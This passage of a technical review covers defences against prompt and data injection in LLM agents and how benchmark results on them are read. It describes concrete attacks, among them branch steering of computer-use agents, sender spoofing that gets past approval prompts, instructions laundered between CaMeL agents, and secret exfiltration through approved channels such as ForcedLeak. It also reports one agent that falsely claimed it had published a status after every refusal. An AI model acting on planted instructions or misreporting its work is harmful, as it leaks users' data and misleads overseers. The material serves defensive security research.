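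Randori kept its utility by endorsing values, which it had to choose while writing the plan, before it read any untrusted data. Without endorsement, it completed 30 of 48 tasks on Qwen3.7-plus and 26 on MiMo-v2.5. Endorsement also explains its two failures. In both, the agent paid a bill by following instructions in a file that the attacker had rewritten, the same case that got past CaMeL in its original tests. Without endorsement, the agent would have refused to pay, but it would also have refused to pay a genuine bill.

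Garby and colleagues call such cases the "semantic limit" of information-flow defences. They note that CaMeL, FIDES and the system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* all have leftover cases, either the payment case or the quoted hotel reviews. The reviews are weaker evidence for a limit because they reflect how AgentDojo scores answers. The payment case is a real limit because the genuine bill and the false one come from the same file and carry the same label, so a control that checks only labels must accept or refuse both.

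## How design-based defences fail in practice

The false bill gets past a label-based control even if the control's developers made no mistakes. Researchers have also found failures of all five premises of the design argument, some in widely used products. The harm can occur because the design allows it or because the installed system departs from a sound design.

### Routes: one click can do many things

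A tool for sending email does one thing, so a control can target it specifically. A computer-use agent, which operates a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks, has no such tool. The same click might log the user in, delete a file or open a malicious website, depending on what is on the screen.

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to computer-use agents. The trusted planner receives no screenshots, so it writes a complete program in advance, with branches for foreseeable situations. As the program runs, a quarantined vision model uses screenshots to answer questions such as where the search box is or whether a cookie notice is covering the page. Its answers supply the click coordinates and determine which branch runs next. The programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, far more than on AgentDojo, and roughly half of their steps were fallbacks that never ran.

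This design keeps only part of the agent's usefulness. Foerster and colleagues tested it on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks. Of the 109 tasks that an undefended agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed, the defended version completed 31 (28%) on its first attempt and 62 (57%) with five attempts at each.

Text on the screen cannot add a step to the program, but an attacker can change the vision model's output and so make the program follow a harmful path it already contains. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one attack, they made an advertising banner look like a cookie notice. Browsing programs usually include a step that finds and clicks the cookie notice, so the agent clicked the banner and landed on the attacker's website. In another attack, they altered a banner's pixels so that the vision model returned false coordinates, along with a plausible explanation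 of how it had found them.

Neither attack adds a step to the plan, so CaMeL's guarantee of control flow integrity holds, but the agent still ends up in the wrong place. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies because coordinates don't reveal what a click will do, so a rule about clicks would have nothing useful to check.

They tried two other checks instead. The first compared the vision model's answer with the page's underlying code. It caught the fake notice in simple banners, whose code identified them as advertisements, but missed it in more elaborate banners where the attacker could replace that code. The second had an independent model confirm the answer. That model struggled to tell fake cookie notices from real ones, and the pixel attack got past it even at a setting so strict that it raised many false alarms.

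Foerster and colleagues still consider the guarantee valuable because it limits the attacker to misdirecting steps already in the plan. One false answer is enough to misdirect a click on a cookie banner, but misdirecting a money transfer could take several coordinated false answers tailored to one plan. A person can also inspect the plan before it runs. They suggest translating coordinates into meaningful actions, such as "press Buy Now", so that policies could check them.

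### Mediation: an audit of four agents

A control can work perfectly and still cover only some of the paths to a harm. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps in four popular open-source agents. They compared each agent's protections with those of an operating system and then tried 16 attacks. The attacker was either someone with permission to message the agent or the author of a skill, an add-on that teaches the agent a new task and may include its own programs.

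| Agent | Approach | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features, no sandbox by default | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a restricted container | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Rewritten for security, with sandboxed tools | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | A core of fewer than 6,000 lines | 7 | 8 | 1 |

Pirch and colleagues recorded file changes and network traffic from inside the operating system, so they didn't have to trust the agent's account of what it had done. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts, so the table shows which attacks can succeed but not how often they would.

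Two attacks succeeded against all four agents. In one, a user told the agent a secret, and a second user asked for it and got it. In the other, a user made the agent send a message to an outsider, although these agents are designed to reply only to people who write to them. None of the agents had a control on either path, so no control malfunctioned. In particular, none isolated one user's data from another's.

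NemoClaw shows how much the position of a boundary matters. Its container stopped attacks on the agent's program files, stored credentials and configuration, and blocked requests to arbitrary websites. But other users' conversations, the agent's memory and its logs were inside the container with the attacker. IronClaw runs tools in a sandbox when it calls them directly, but not when it reaches them through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

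The main tests used an open-weight Qwen model. When Pirch and colleagues switched OpenClaw to GPT-5.5 without adapting their prompts, only 5 of the 16 attacks succeeded, although OpenClaw's controls were the same. In the earlier formula, the new model lowered *p* and left *b* unchanged. On IronClaw, six of the seven previously successful attacks still worked with GPT-5.5. In the seventh, the model retrieved the other user's secret but showed only a redacted version.

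To fix this, Pirch and colleagues propose giving each user a separate session store and workspace. They reported their findings to the developers of all four agents. They had used the recommended settings wherever possible, so an expert could probably have configured the agents more safely, but the researchers argue that ordinary users shouldn't have to.

### Tampering: text that passes for a trusted fact

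A user might tell an agent to act only on messages from Alice. The mail server records who sent each message, and an outsider can't change that record. But the agent's model receives the record and the message body as one piece of text, so an attacker can write a body that looks like the end of one message and the start of another from Alice.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, distinguish this attack from the injection of instructions. Let *I* be the instructions, *T* the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *A* the attacker's text, and let ∥ mean that two texts are joined. In both attacks, *A* arrives as part of the untrusted data. The difference is in how the model treats it:

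Instruction injection: LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* ∥ *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* ∥ *A*, *T*, *U*)

Data injection: LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* ∥ *A*) ≈ LLM(*I*, *T* ∥ *A*, *U*)

In data injection, the agent keeps doing the user's task but acts on false information about who wrote something, which button is which, or what an earlier tool call returned.

The escaping used to prevent SQL injection doesn't carry over to language models. Software that stores a message marks any punctuation in the body as ordinary text, and a parser treats it that way, but a language model only estimates where one field ends and the next begins. In tests on six models without an agent, data injection succeeded in 31% to 43% of cases with JSON, a common format for tool results. With GPT-5.2, it worked almost as well when the attacker used dollar signs instead of JSON's quotation marks.

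Choi and colleagues found the weakness in six products. A planted product review could make browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, mistake a button such as "Buy Now" for "Read More" and press it. The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI ran a stranger's command because it seemed to come from the project's maintainer, whose advice the user had told them to follow. These agents ask for approval before running a command, but they justified the request with the same false information. ChatGPT Atlas resisted the button attack because it identifies the parts of a page with random strings that an attacker can't easily predict. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

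To test defences, Choi and colleagues added 108 data injection attacks to AgentDojo and ran them against agents based on GPT-5.2.

| Defence | How it works | Successful data injections |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | A classifier screens incoming text | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A model compares the agent's actions with the request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | The agent plans before it reads untrusted data | 40.7% |
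| Randomisation | Field names include a random string | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policies | A quarantined model reads untrusted data | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal mode | Policies also check where data came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Rules restrict tools and arguments | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | Labels also cover the effects of branches | 0.0% |

The benchmark's 935 instruction injections succeeded in 0.0% to 0.7% of cases with these defences. This is little evidence that the defences work, because the rate was 0.2% with no defence. GPT-5.2's training had made it resistant to planted instructions but gave it no comparable protection against planted facts.

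The classifier flagged about a third of the instruction injections and none of the data injections, which contain nothing that looks like an instruction. AlignmentCheck let 94 of the 108 attacks through because the agent's actions matched the user's request. It referred the other 14 to a person, but gave the right reason for only one. Progent stopped an attack when its rules happened to restrict the argument that the attacker had changed. Randomisation failed mainly when the attacker added an item, such as a false transaction, to a list and the agent processed the whole list without looking at the field names.

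Without policies, CaMeL is vulnerable to false values, as the dual-LLM pattern is. In normal mode, the policies should have caught many of these values, but Choi and colleagues found that the code dropped the label when the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's result. They reported this to CaMeL's developers as a bug, so the 23.1% result in normal mode doesn't show how well CaMeL would work with correct labels. Strict mode stopped every attack but completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent.

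The record of who sent the message was correct throughout, but the model misread it. A control that looks up the sender with ordinary code would still identify the sender correctly. The tampering premise is false for a control that relies on the model's account of the facts, even if nobody can alter the control or the record.

### One agent's output as another agent's request

CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, but in a multi-agent system, one agent's "user" may be another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built such a system from three CaMeL agents, all running GPT-5.2. An orchestrator took the user's request, a database agent looked up information, and a notification agent could send email and Slack messages.

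The user asked for a summary of the job applicants to go to Julie on Slack. Someone had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The attack then went through these steps:

1. The database agent returned the records. Its planner never saw them, so its program didn't change.
2. The orchestrator's quarantined model summarised the records. The orchestrator's planner didn't see them either.
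3. The orchestrator inserted the summary into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it to Julie.
4. The notification agent's planner read that sentence as its user's request, including the planted instruction, and wrote a program that sent the Slack message and also the email.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They ran the agents without security policies because they were testing whether control flow integrity would survive. Policies inside the notification agent would probably not have helped much. A rule that accepts any address the user typed would accept this one, because it arrived in what the agent treated as the user's message.

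They also show that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, control flow integrity fails in any system where one agent calls another and some tool returns untrusted data, even if each agent has this property on its own. Protecting each agent individually still stops attacks that depend on hijacking an agent through its own tool results. One known attack of this kind failed in all five attempts.

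The proposed repair, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. The calling agent sends its instructions through one and any values derived from untrusted data, with their labels attached, through the other. The receiving agent's planner sees the instructions but not the values. On MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo for several agents, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The constructed attack exposed a gap in the separate agents, which would have looked almost perfect judging by those averages alone.

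### Policy: approving a destination does not approve the payload

The mail gate described earlier would let the assistant send a login code to a supplier in the address book. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) measured the same mistake in a coding agent that has to upload a status report to an approved service. A planted instruction tells the agent to include a secret from a settings file in the upload.

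The defence combined three components. A guard examines each tool call the model proposes and checks the destination of any upload. A sandbox makes protected files read-only and runs the tools without a network connection. The lack of a connection also blocks legitimate uploads, so a mediator outside the sandbox sends the requests the guard has approved. In a final configuration, the mediator also refuses any upload that contains a complete line from a sensitive file.

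Singh and Srinivasa ran a pilot and then a larger set of tasks, repeating each task once. They put a new fake secret in each run and determined the outcome by checking what the receiving servers got and which files had changed.

| Controls | Pilot: harmful attack runs | Pilot: ordinary tasks completed | Larger set: harmful attack runs | Larger set: ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
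| None | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with the line check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox prevented all observed harm, and the only ordinary tasks it broke were those that needed an upload. The mediator restored those uploads but also delivered secrets along with them. The guard had access to their contents and enforced its policy correctly, but the policy had no rule about contents, so the guard let the stolen secrets through.

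The line check closed the gap in the pilot but missed leaks in the larger set. There, the agent sent only the secret's value, without the name that preceded it in the file, so no complete line matched. In a separate test, the check also missed secrets that the agent had encoded. The original detector used to measure leaks missed three of the eight encoded leaks in that test. Two of those three occurred with only the guard in place, and counting them raised the guard's harmful runs from two to four out of six.

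Singh and Srinivasa then restricted the agent to publishing a fixed status line, with or without an encoded copy of one public file. This blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate uploads because the agent had written a line break as a backslash and the letter n, as the project's instructions displayed it. After every refusal, the agent reported that it had published the status. A second version that tolerated differences in formatting allowed both legitimate uploads and still blocked both attacks.

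That result comes from four runs with a rule written after the earlier failures, and the whole study used one local model on tasks that Singh and Srinivasa wrote themselves. The evidence is too limited to show how common such leaks are, but it does show that a policy restricting a message's destination can leave the contents completely unrestricted. The gap could be closed here because the legitimate message was known in advance, which isn't true for a mail assistant, whose replies are different every time.

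### How lost utility puts pressure on a policy

The mediator exists because the sandbox prevented useful work. AgentDyn, whose tasks all require the agent to change its plan as it goes, gives an idea of how strong that pressure could become. Li and colleagues tested four of the designs from earlier sections on it. With GPT-4o as the agent, they got these results:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success |
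|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL also scored zero on both measures with the three other models in the main comparison, because it can't add steps to its program after reading something new. The tool filter removed tools that seemed irrelevant at the start but later proved necessary. Progent's policy writer had to choose among more tools than on AgentDojo, and its mistakes accumulated until the agent had lost most of the tools it needed. DRIFT, which starts with a plan but can approve departures from it, kept more of its utility.

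AgentDyn overstates the average loss for anyone whose tasks are mostly predictable, because it deliberately excludes those tasks. But a company whose assistant fails at most of what users ask will probably not keep the strict settings. It could automatically approve every policy change, mark more sources as trusted, or add an exception like the mediator. Each of these changes makes the agent more useful by allowing something the original argument ruled out.

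In the AgentDyn experiment, agents kept stopping to ask for confirmation, which lowered their scores, so Li and colleagues instructed them to complete every task without asking. In a deployed agent, the same instruction would remove a safeguard.

An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly warns that connecting an insecure agent to a real system can lead a company to make more risky connections. If nothing bad happens for a while, the next one seems safer. The article has no data on how often companies loosen their controls.

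Li and colleagues instead conclude from their results that training the model may be more practical than restricting it. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in data, completed 55.0% of the tasks, while CaMeL completed none. Attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded 9.0% of the time, but this is a statistical result for one standard attack text.

### Code: small errors and an expired domain

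The audit by Pirch and colleagues also found protections that existed but didn't work as intended. OpenClaw has a security check that searches add-ons for a command that runs arbitrary text as code. The check recognises the command only if its parentheses are on the same line, so an attacker can evade it by moving them to the next line. Minor sandboxing mistakes let the auditors change IronClaw's configuration and extract NemoClaw's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. CaMeL's loss of labels in normal mode is another example of a protection that didn't work as intended.

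Such errors are common in young projects. OpenClaw had accumulated more than 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities within about five months of its release, five of them critical.

The fifth premise has to cover configuration as well as code, as Salesforce discovered in 2025. Its agent platform, Agentforce, can answer employees' questions about sales enquiries, including those strangers submit through a web form. Researchers at the security company Noma put instructions in a form's description field. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, its answer included an image whose web address contained customers' email addresses. Displaying the image would send the email addresses to whoever ran the site hosting it.

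Salesforce had tried to prevent this with a rule in the web page that allowed images only from approved domains, much as Willison had recommended for the dual-LLM pattern. However, the list still included a domain whose registration had expired (Willison, 2025). The researchers registered it, for about five dollars according to O'Reilly, and the rule then allowed the image, as it was written to do.

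Noma named the vulnerability ForcedLeak. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, reports that Noma disclosed it to the company on 28 July 2025 and that Salesforce introduced a new restriction on 8 September. The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) quotes Salesforce saying that the services behind Agentforce "will enforce the Trusted URL allowlist". Salesforce also took back control of the expired domain. The new restriction checks addresses closer to the agent, but it also relies on a list of approved addresses, so someone still has to remove domains that the company gives up.

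While working on that fix, Salesforce also began requiring human confirmation for more of the agent's actions, such as cancelling an order or resetting a password. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* for August 2025 present this as general protection against prompt injection. Confirmation would not have stopped ForcedLeak, which required only that the employee read an answer with an image in it.

### Which failures refute a design

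One way to sort these failures is to ask whether the attack would still work if the system were built and configured exactly as its design argument describes. ForcedLeak would not, because a correct allowlist would have excluded the expired domain. IronClaw's configuration would have been out of reach if its sandbox had covered everything it was supposed to. Such failures don't refute the design argument, because the system in use wasn't the one it described. The remedy is to fix the installation.

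The fake cookie notice would still work, because the agent follows its plan and every component works as designed. Whether this refutes the design depends on what its developers claimed. Control flow integrity guarantees that untrusted text cannot add steps to a plan, and the attack adds none. The claim that the agent can't be led to a malicious website goes beyond what the design supports. Similarly, the guard that checked only destinations supported the claim that uploads go only to the approved service, but not the claim that secrets stay inside.

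The three CaMeL agents are harder to classify. A defender of CaMeL could argue that the developers used it outside its assumptions, because the single-agent argument requires a trustworthy request and the notification agent didn't receive one. That would make them like a company that ignores the conditions of Dongol's fence theorem. But the multi-agent result implies that more careful installation wouldn't have solved the problem. As long as the agents pass everything in a single message, some request will expose a planner to untrusted text. A company that wants agents to call one another therefore needs a different design, such as multi-CaMeL.

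The missing isolation between users in the audit doesn't fit either category, because no design argument covered that path. There was no argument that could be refuted or defence that could be installed incorrectly.

Calling a failure a deployment error can also shield a design from criticism it deserves. If the argument that a design is secure holds only under settings that make the agent nearly useless, its defenders can blame every failure on the people who changed those settings. CaMeL's strict mode stopped all 108 data injections but completed little more than a third of the ordinary tasks. If most companies would turn strict mode off for that reason, its perfect score is weak evidence about the security of the agents they will run.

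## What it means when a benchmark shows no effect

A company can test a control by running the same attacks with the control off and then with it on. The control's effect is the attack success rate without it minus the rate with it. A null result means the test found no difference between the two rates.

The mail company's null result was a floor effect. 0 of 100 planted emails succeeded under both the old and new arrangements, and attack success can't go below zero, so the test could not show a benefit. Another company might find that 30 of 100 attacks succeed without its control and 30 of 100 succeed with it. Those attacks work, so a control that stopped them would have lowered the second number. Either the control allows calls it should refuse, or the attacks reach their goal by a route it doesn't cover.

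Even if 30 attacks succeed both with and without the control, the control may still have a small benefit. With 100 attacks in each arm of the test, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 13 percentage points either way. That rules out a control that stops half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, a 15-point reduction, but not one that stops a quarter of them. Whatever the explanation, the second company has something to fix, because 30% of the attacks still get through.

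### Finding the cause

For a control to show an effect, the planted text has to reach the model, and the model has to issue the harmful call. The call has to go through the control, which has to refuse it, and it has to be a call that nothing else would have stopped. The scoring code then has to record the outcome correctly. A null result can occur when any of these conditions fails, so the most useful tool is a log of each step for every attack.

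| Cause | Typical result | Check that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Floor effect | 0 and 0 | With the control off, count how often the model attempts the harmful call |
| Channel not exercised | 0 and 0, or equal higher rates | Trace where the planted text entered and which call did the harm |
| Another layer masks the control | 0 and 0 | Turn the other layers off and compare the combinations |
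| Too few attacks | A small difference or none | Calculate the sample size before the test and a confidence interval after it |
| Faulty scoring | Any | Compare the scores with the logs by hand, including for an attack known to work |
| Control not active | Equal rates | Look for the control's own record of each decision |
| Control ineffective | Equal rates above zero | Find harmful calls that the control examined and allowed |

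A benchmark that shows no effect justifies replacing a control only if the control itself is ineffective. If the attacks used another channel, the company may need a second control, but it has no evidence against the first. For example, if the planted emails had made the reader leak login codes by fetching a web address, removing the reader's sending tool would not have changed the attack success rate, but it would still have been worthwhile.

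An inactive control and an ineffective one can be hard to tell apart from the outside. When CaMeL's code dropped the labels on extracted values, its policy checks still ran but used the wrong facts. A log that recorded only "policy checked" would have looked normal, so the log has to include the facts behind each decision.

### How many attacks a test needs

In Cheng and Tsao's first run, attacks succeeded against an undefended agent 2.83% of the time. At that rate, the probability that 100 independent attacks all fail is (1 − 0.0283)¹⁰⁰, or 5.7%. About one in 18 such tests would therefore make a vulnerable agent look immune.

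Two or three successes are the most likely outcomes. Suppose there are three without the control and none with it. If the control did nothing, each success would be equally likely to fall in either arm, and all three would land in the same arm about a quarter of the time (2 × ½³). Fisher's exact test, the standard method for small counts, therefore gives a *p*-value of about 0.25. Researchers usually require a value below 0.05 to call a difference significant. When one arm has no successes, the other needs at least six to meet that threshold, since six give a value of about 0.03 (2 × ½⁶) and five give about 0.06.

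Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. If 2.83% of attacks succeed without the control, about 280 attacks in each arm give an 80% chance of the six or more successes needed to show a significant effect from a control that stops every attack. Detecting a weaker control's effect would take more attacks. With only 100 attacks in each arm, even a perfect control would produce a significant result about 6.5% of the time. The number needed for 80% power with a perfect control falls to 25 per arm if the undefended rate is 30%, and rises to about 790 if it is 1%.

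When all *n* attacks fail, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. At that rate, all *n* attacks would fail 5% of the time.

| Result | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 9.5% |
| 0 of 100 | 3.0% |
| 0 of 649 | 0.46% |

The mail company's result of 0 of 100 without the control is thus compatible with a true theft rate of 3%. If its staff receive 1,000 similar emails a year, a perfect control could be preventing up to 30 thefts a year, and the test would probably have missed the difference. The 3% bound applies only to emails like those in the test, not to more effective ones that an attacker might write.

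These calculations assume that the attacks are independent, but repeated runs of one task are not. If an agent ignores a planted instruction once, it will probably ignore the same text in the same place again, so the second run adds little information. For example, none of Garby and colleagues' 432 attacks succeeded against Randori on MiMo-v2.5. If the attacks were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.7%. But the 432 runs were 144 combinations of task and attack, each repeated three times, and if the repeats added nothing, the bound would be 2.1%. The 144 combinations were not fully independent either, because they shared 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals.

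A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. If a company runs 10 tasks 10 times each and ρ is 0.5, its 100 runs carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. The upper bound after 100 failures is then about 15%, not 3%. Results from different tasks can also be correlated if every attack uses the same wording, because a model that has learned to ignore that wording will resist every attack.

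### Benchmarks that create or hide an effect

Running a benchmark more times doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a serious case in Agent Security Bench, one of the two benchmarks on which Shi and colleagues tested Progent. The agent divides each task into two parts and selects tools for each. The benchmark then adds the attacker's tool to the selection, whether or not the agent chose it, and counts the attack as successful if the agent calls that tool. With no defence, 73.6% of attacks against GPT-4o succeeded, but the rate fell to 9.25% when the agent could choose freely from a set that still included the attacker's tools.

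A control that removed unselected tools could therefore appear to reduce attack success by more than 60 points on the original benchmark, largely because the benchmark had added those tools. On the corrected version, attack success would already be low, so the same control could reduce it only slightly.

The benchmark's utility score is also unreliable. The tools return fixed answers regardless of their arguments, so the score depends only on whether the agent called the expected tools. A Llama 70B model got a perfect score by calling every available tool at every step. A run also scores zero for utility if the agent calls an attack tool, even if it completes the user's task. Blocking the attack tool can therefore raise the utility score without making the agent more useful.

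AgentDojo has smaller problems of this kind. In some cases the planted text replaces information the user's task requires, such as the items and amounts on a bill, so the agent fails the task even if it ignores the attack. One Slack task counts as complete only if the recipient's inbox contains exactly one new message, so an agent that sends the right summary and then a second message fails. After *Indirect Prompt Injections* corrected such cases, the undefended agent's utility under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%.

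Attack scores can be wrong as well. Costa and colleagues found that AgentDojo had counted some calls as successful attacks even though the policy had blocked them. If a scorer made that mistake every time, the attack score could be 30 both with and without a control that worked perfectly.

Weak attacks in a benchmark are harder to correct. *Indirect Prompt Injections* also tested a simple defence called the Sanitizer, in which a language model rewrites each tool result to remove planted instructions before the agent reads it. This reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 57.7% to zero with GPT-4o. CaMeL's published result is also zero, even though CaMeL, unlike the Sanitizer, doesn't depend on a model recognising hostile text.

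Better-disguised attacks did reveal differences between defences that had looked alike. PromptArmor, which uses a model to find and delete injections, had a published attack success rate of 0.47% on AgentDojo. On the Slack tasks, seven fixed templates that hid the instruction in trustworthy-looking metadata succeeded about five times as often against PromptArmor as against the Sanitizer. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, the "enhanced" attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time with no defence in place and the basic ones 8.3%, probably because the enhanced attacks look too obviously malicious. *Indirect Prompt Injections* recommends that researchers stop using InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench for security evaluations.

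### The same text in a different place

A benchmark can contain strong attacks and score them correctly but still put them where the control being tested doesn't apply. AgentDojo normally plants its attack text in tool results, but agents also read tool descriptions, which outsiders may write when the tools come from outside servers.

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, put identical attack texts in tool results and in tool descriptions and tested them on 13 models. Everything else stayed the same, including the attacker's goal and the scoring. Gemini 3 Flash followed 8.8% of the attacks in tool results and 74.6% of those in tool descriptions. GPT-4.1 followed 54.9% of the attacks in tool results and 6.8% of those in tool descriptions.

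In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models (44.9%), the model that was safer in one test was more vulnerable in the other. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of the pairs, so the ranking in one test was a poor guide to the ranking in the other. The location where a given model was more vulnerable was fairly consistent, however. When Sakib and colleagues used three of AgentDojo's settings to predict which location would be worse for a model in the fourth, they were right 76.9% of the time.

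Most models were not much more vulnerable through tool descriptions than through tool results. Testing only tool results underestimated a model's worse rate by 9.1 points on average, but the median was 1.4 points. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 accounted for much of the average.

A control can show no effect because the test never attacks the channel it protects. Suppose a company tests a control that vets tool descriptions, but all the test attacks are in tool results. On GPT-4.1, the control would show no effect even though many attacks succeed. On Gemini 3 Flash, few of these attacks would succeed even without the control, and the test would miss the channel where the model most needs protection. How well a defence works also depends on where the attack is placed. Repeating the user's request and marking untrusted text both worked much better against attacks in tool results than against those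 in tool descriptions, while a tool filter that considered the descriptions worked against both.

### PACE and a test of its parts

Comparing a complete defence with no defence doesn't show which part made the difference. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a control on eight benchmarks, then switched its three parts on and off separately. The experiments produced both kinds of null result.

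PACE checks each tool call immediately before it runs. Reviewing an agent's add-ons in advance can't replace this check. Suppose a mail add-on's code sends whatever message the model writes, and the instructions for writing it are in a plain-language description. A harmless version and one whose description includes an instruction to put a password in the message can have the same code. Li and colleagues prove that if a reviewer's evidence can't distinguish two such versions, the reviewer can't safely exempt either from checks at run time.

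The three parts do different jobs:

- Path confinement keeps a graph of where data came from and which calls handled it. If untrusted or protected data could reach a harmful effect, it finds the cheapest set of connections to cut, which usually means blocking the call.
- Effect verification lists what the call would do and checks each effect against permissions derived from the user's request. Text that the agent reads later can't add permissions.
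- Boundary adaptation operates where the call is about to run, and mainly prevents needless refusals.

The proofs and the experiments cover different configurations. In PACE-C, the certified configuration, the final action must preserve the cut, and any changed call must pass effect verification again. If the graph and labels are complete and the other assumptions hold, no tracked chain from a protected source can reach a harmful effect.

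All the experiments used PACE-P. This configuration lets some low-impact calls through even if they fail the permission check, and it can apply a prepared repair to a call without checking the result. If effect verification accepts a call that path confinement blocked, PACE-P can also restore it, which reopens the blocked path. Under similar assumptions, PACE-P still has the weaker guarantee that an unauthorised effect that is irreversible or reaches outsiders can occur only through a prepared repair.

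Such overrides were common on AgentDyn, where path confinement proposed a cut in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls. The agent recovered its usefulness because effect verification overrode the cuts. With path confinement alone, the agent completed none of the AgentDyn tasks in the smaller experiment. PACE's good utility scores therefore come from a configuration without the path guarantee, and the certified configuration might be far less useful.

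The main comparison covered 79 combinations of model and attack type, using Qwen-3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. Li and colleagues had excluded some combinations, including two in which no attack succeeded without a defence. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 combinations and tied for the lowest in 14, while another defence had a lower rate in 3. On the full benchmarks, PACE reduced utility by at most 2.92 points. The comparison appears to contain at least one copying mistake, because CaMeL's results with Qwen on the benchmark PASB repeat five consecutive numbers from a different defence's results on Agent Security Bench.

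The experiment on the parts used 1,167 cases and only the Qwen model. Each case ran under all eight combinations of the three parts, for 9,336 outcomes. These are the attack success rates with no part, with each part alone and with all three:

| Benchmark | None | Path confinement | Effect verification | Boundary adaptation | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 37.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
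| AgentDyn | 25.0% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| PASB | 41.4% | 31.0% | 0.0% | 41.4% | 0.0% |
| MSB | 24.8% | 7.1% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MCPTox | 5.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 14.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.6% | 0.0% |
| InjecAgent, enhanced attacks | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Agent Security Bench | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WASP, plain text | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
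| WASP, web addresses | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PASB mostly tests attacks on an agent's memory, and 41.4% of its attacks succeeded with or without boundary adaptation. This null result is informative because effect verification stopped all of the same attacks. Boundary adaptation evidently doesn't address them.

On Agent Security Bench and the enhanced InjecAgent attacks, every combination had an attack success rate of zero, including the agent with no defence. As Li and colleagues point out, these results can't show that any part helps. The zeros occurred only in the smaller set of cases. In the full runs, attacks on the same undefended model succeeded between 13% and 89% of the time on Agent Security Bench, depending on the attack type. Chance can't explain 280 failures at such rates. The smaller set had a different mixture of tasks, but the undefended agent also scored zero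 for utility on all 280 cases, compared with 30% in the full run. An audit traced those utility zeros to the benchmark's official scoring but did not explain them. An agent that completes none of its own tasks may fail at the attacker's for the same reason, so the zero attack success rate could reflect a fault in the runs or the scoring rather than resistance to attack.

In AgentDojo, either path confinement or effect verification was enough to stop the attacks, so each masked the other's effect. Turning off just one of them in the complete system left attack success at zero, so an engineer testing one part at a time would see no effect from either. With both off, 33.3% of attacks succeeded. The two parts differed in how much they reduced utility, which was 76.8% for the undefended agent, 64.6% with effect verification alone, and 13.6% with path confinement alone.

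The WASP results mostly illustrate the limits of small samples. WASP contributed only 24 cases, so a rate of 8.3% represents one or two successful attacks. Combining effect verification with boundary adaptation seemed to double the attack success rate for web addresses to 16.7%, but the increase was only one or two attacks. Each of the 1,167 cases ran only once per combination, and Li and colleagues do not claim that the differences are statistically significant.

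The small loss of utility in the main comparison didn't hold for the smaller set either. The complete system reduced utility from 66.7% to 33.3% on that set's 60 AgentDyn cases.

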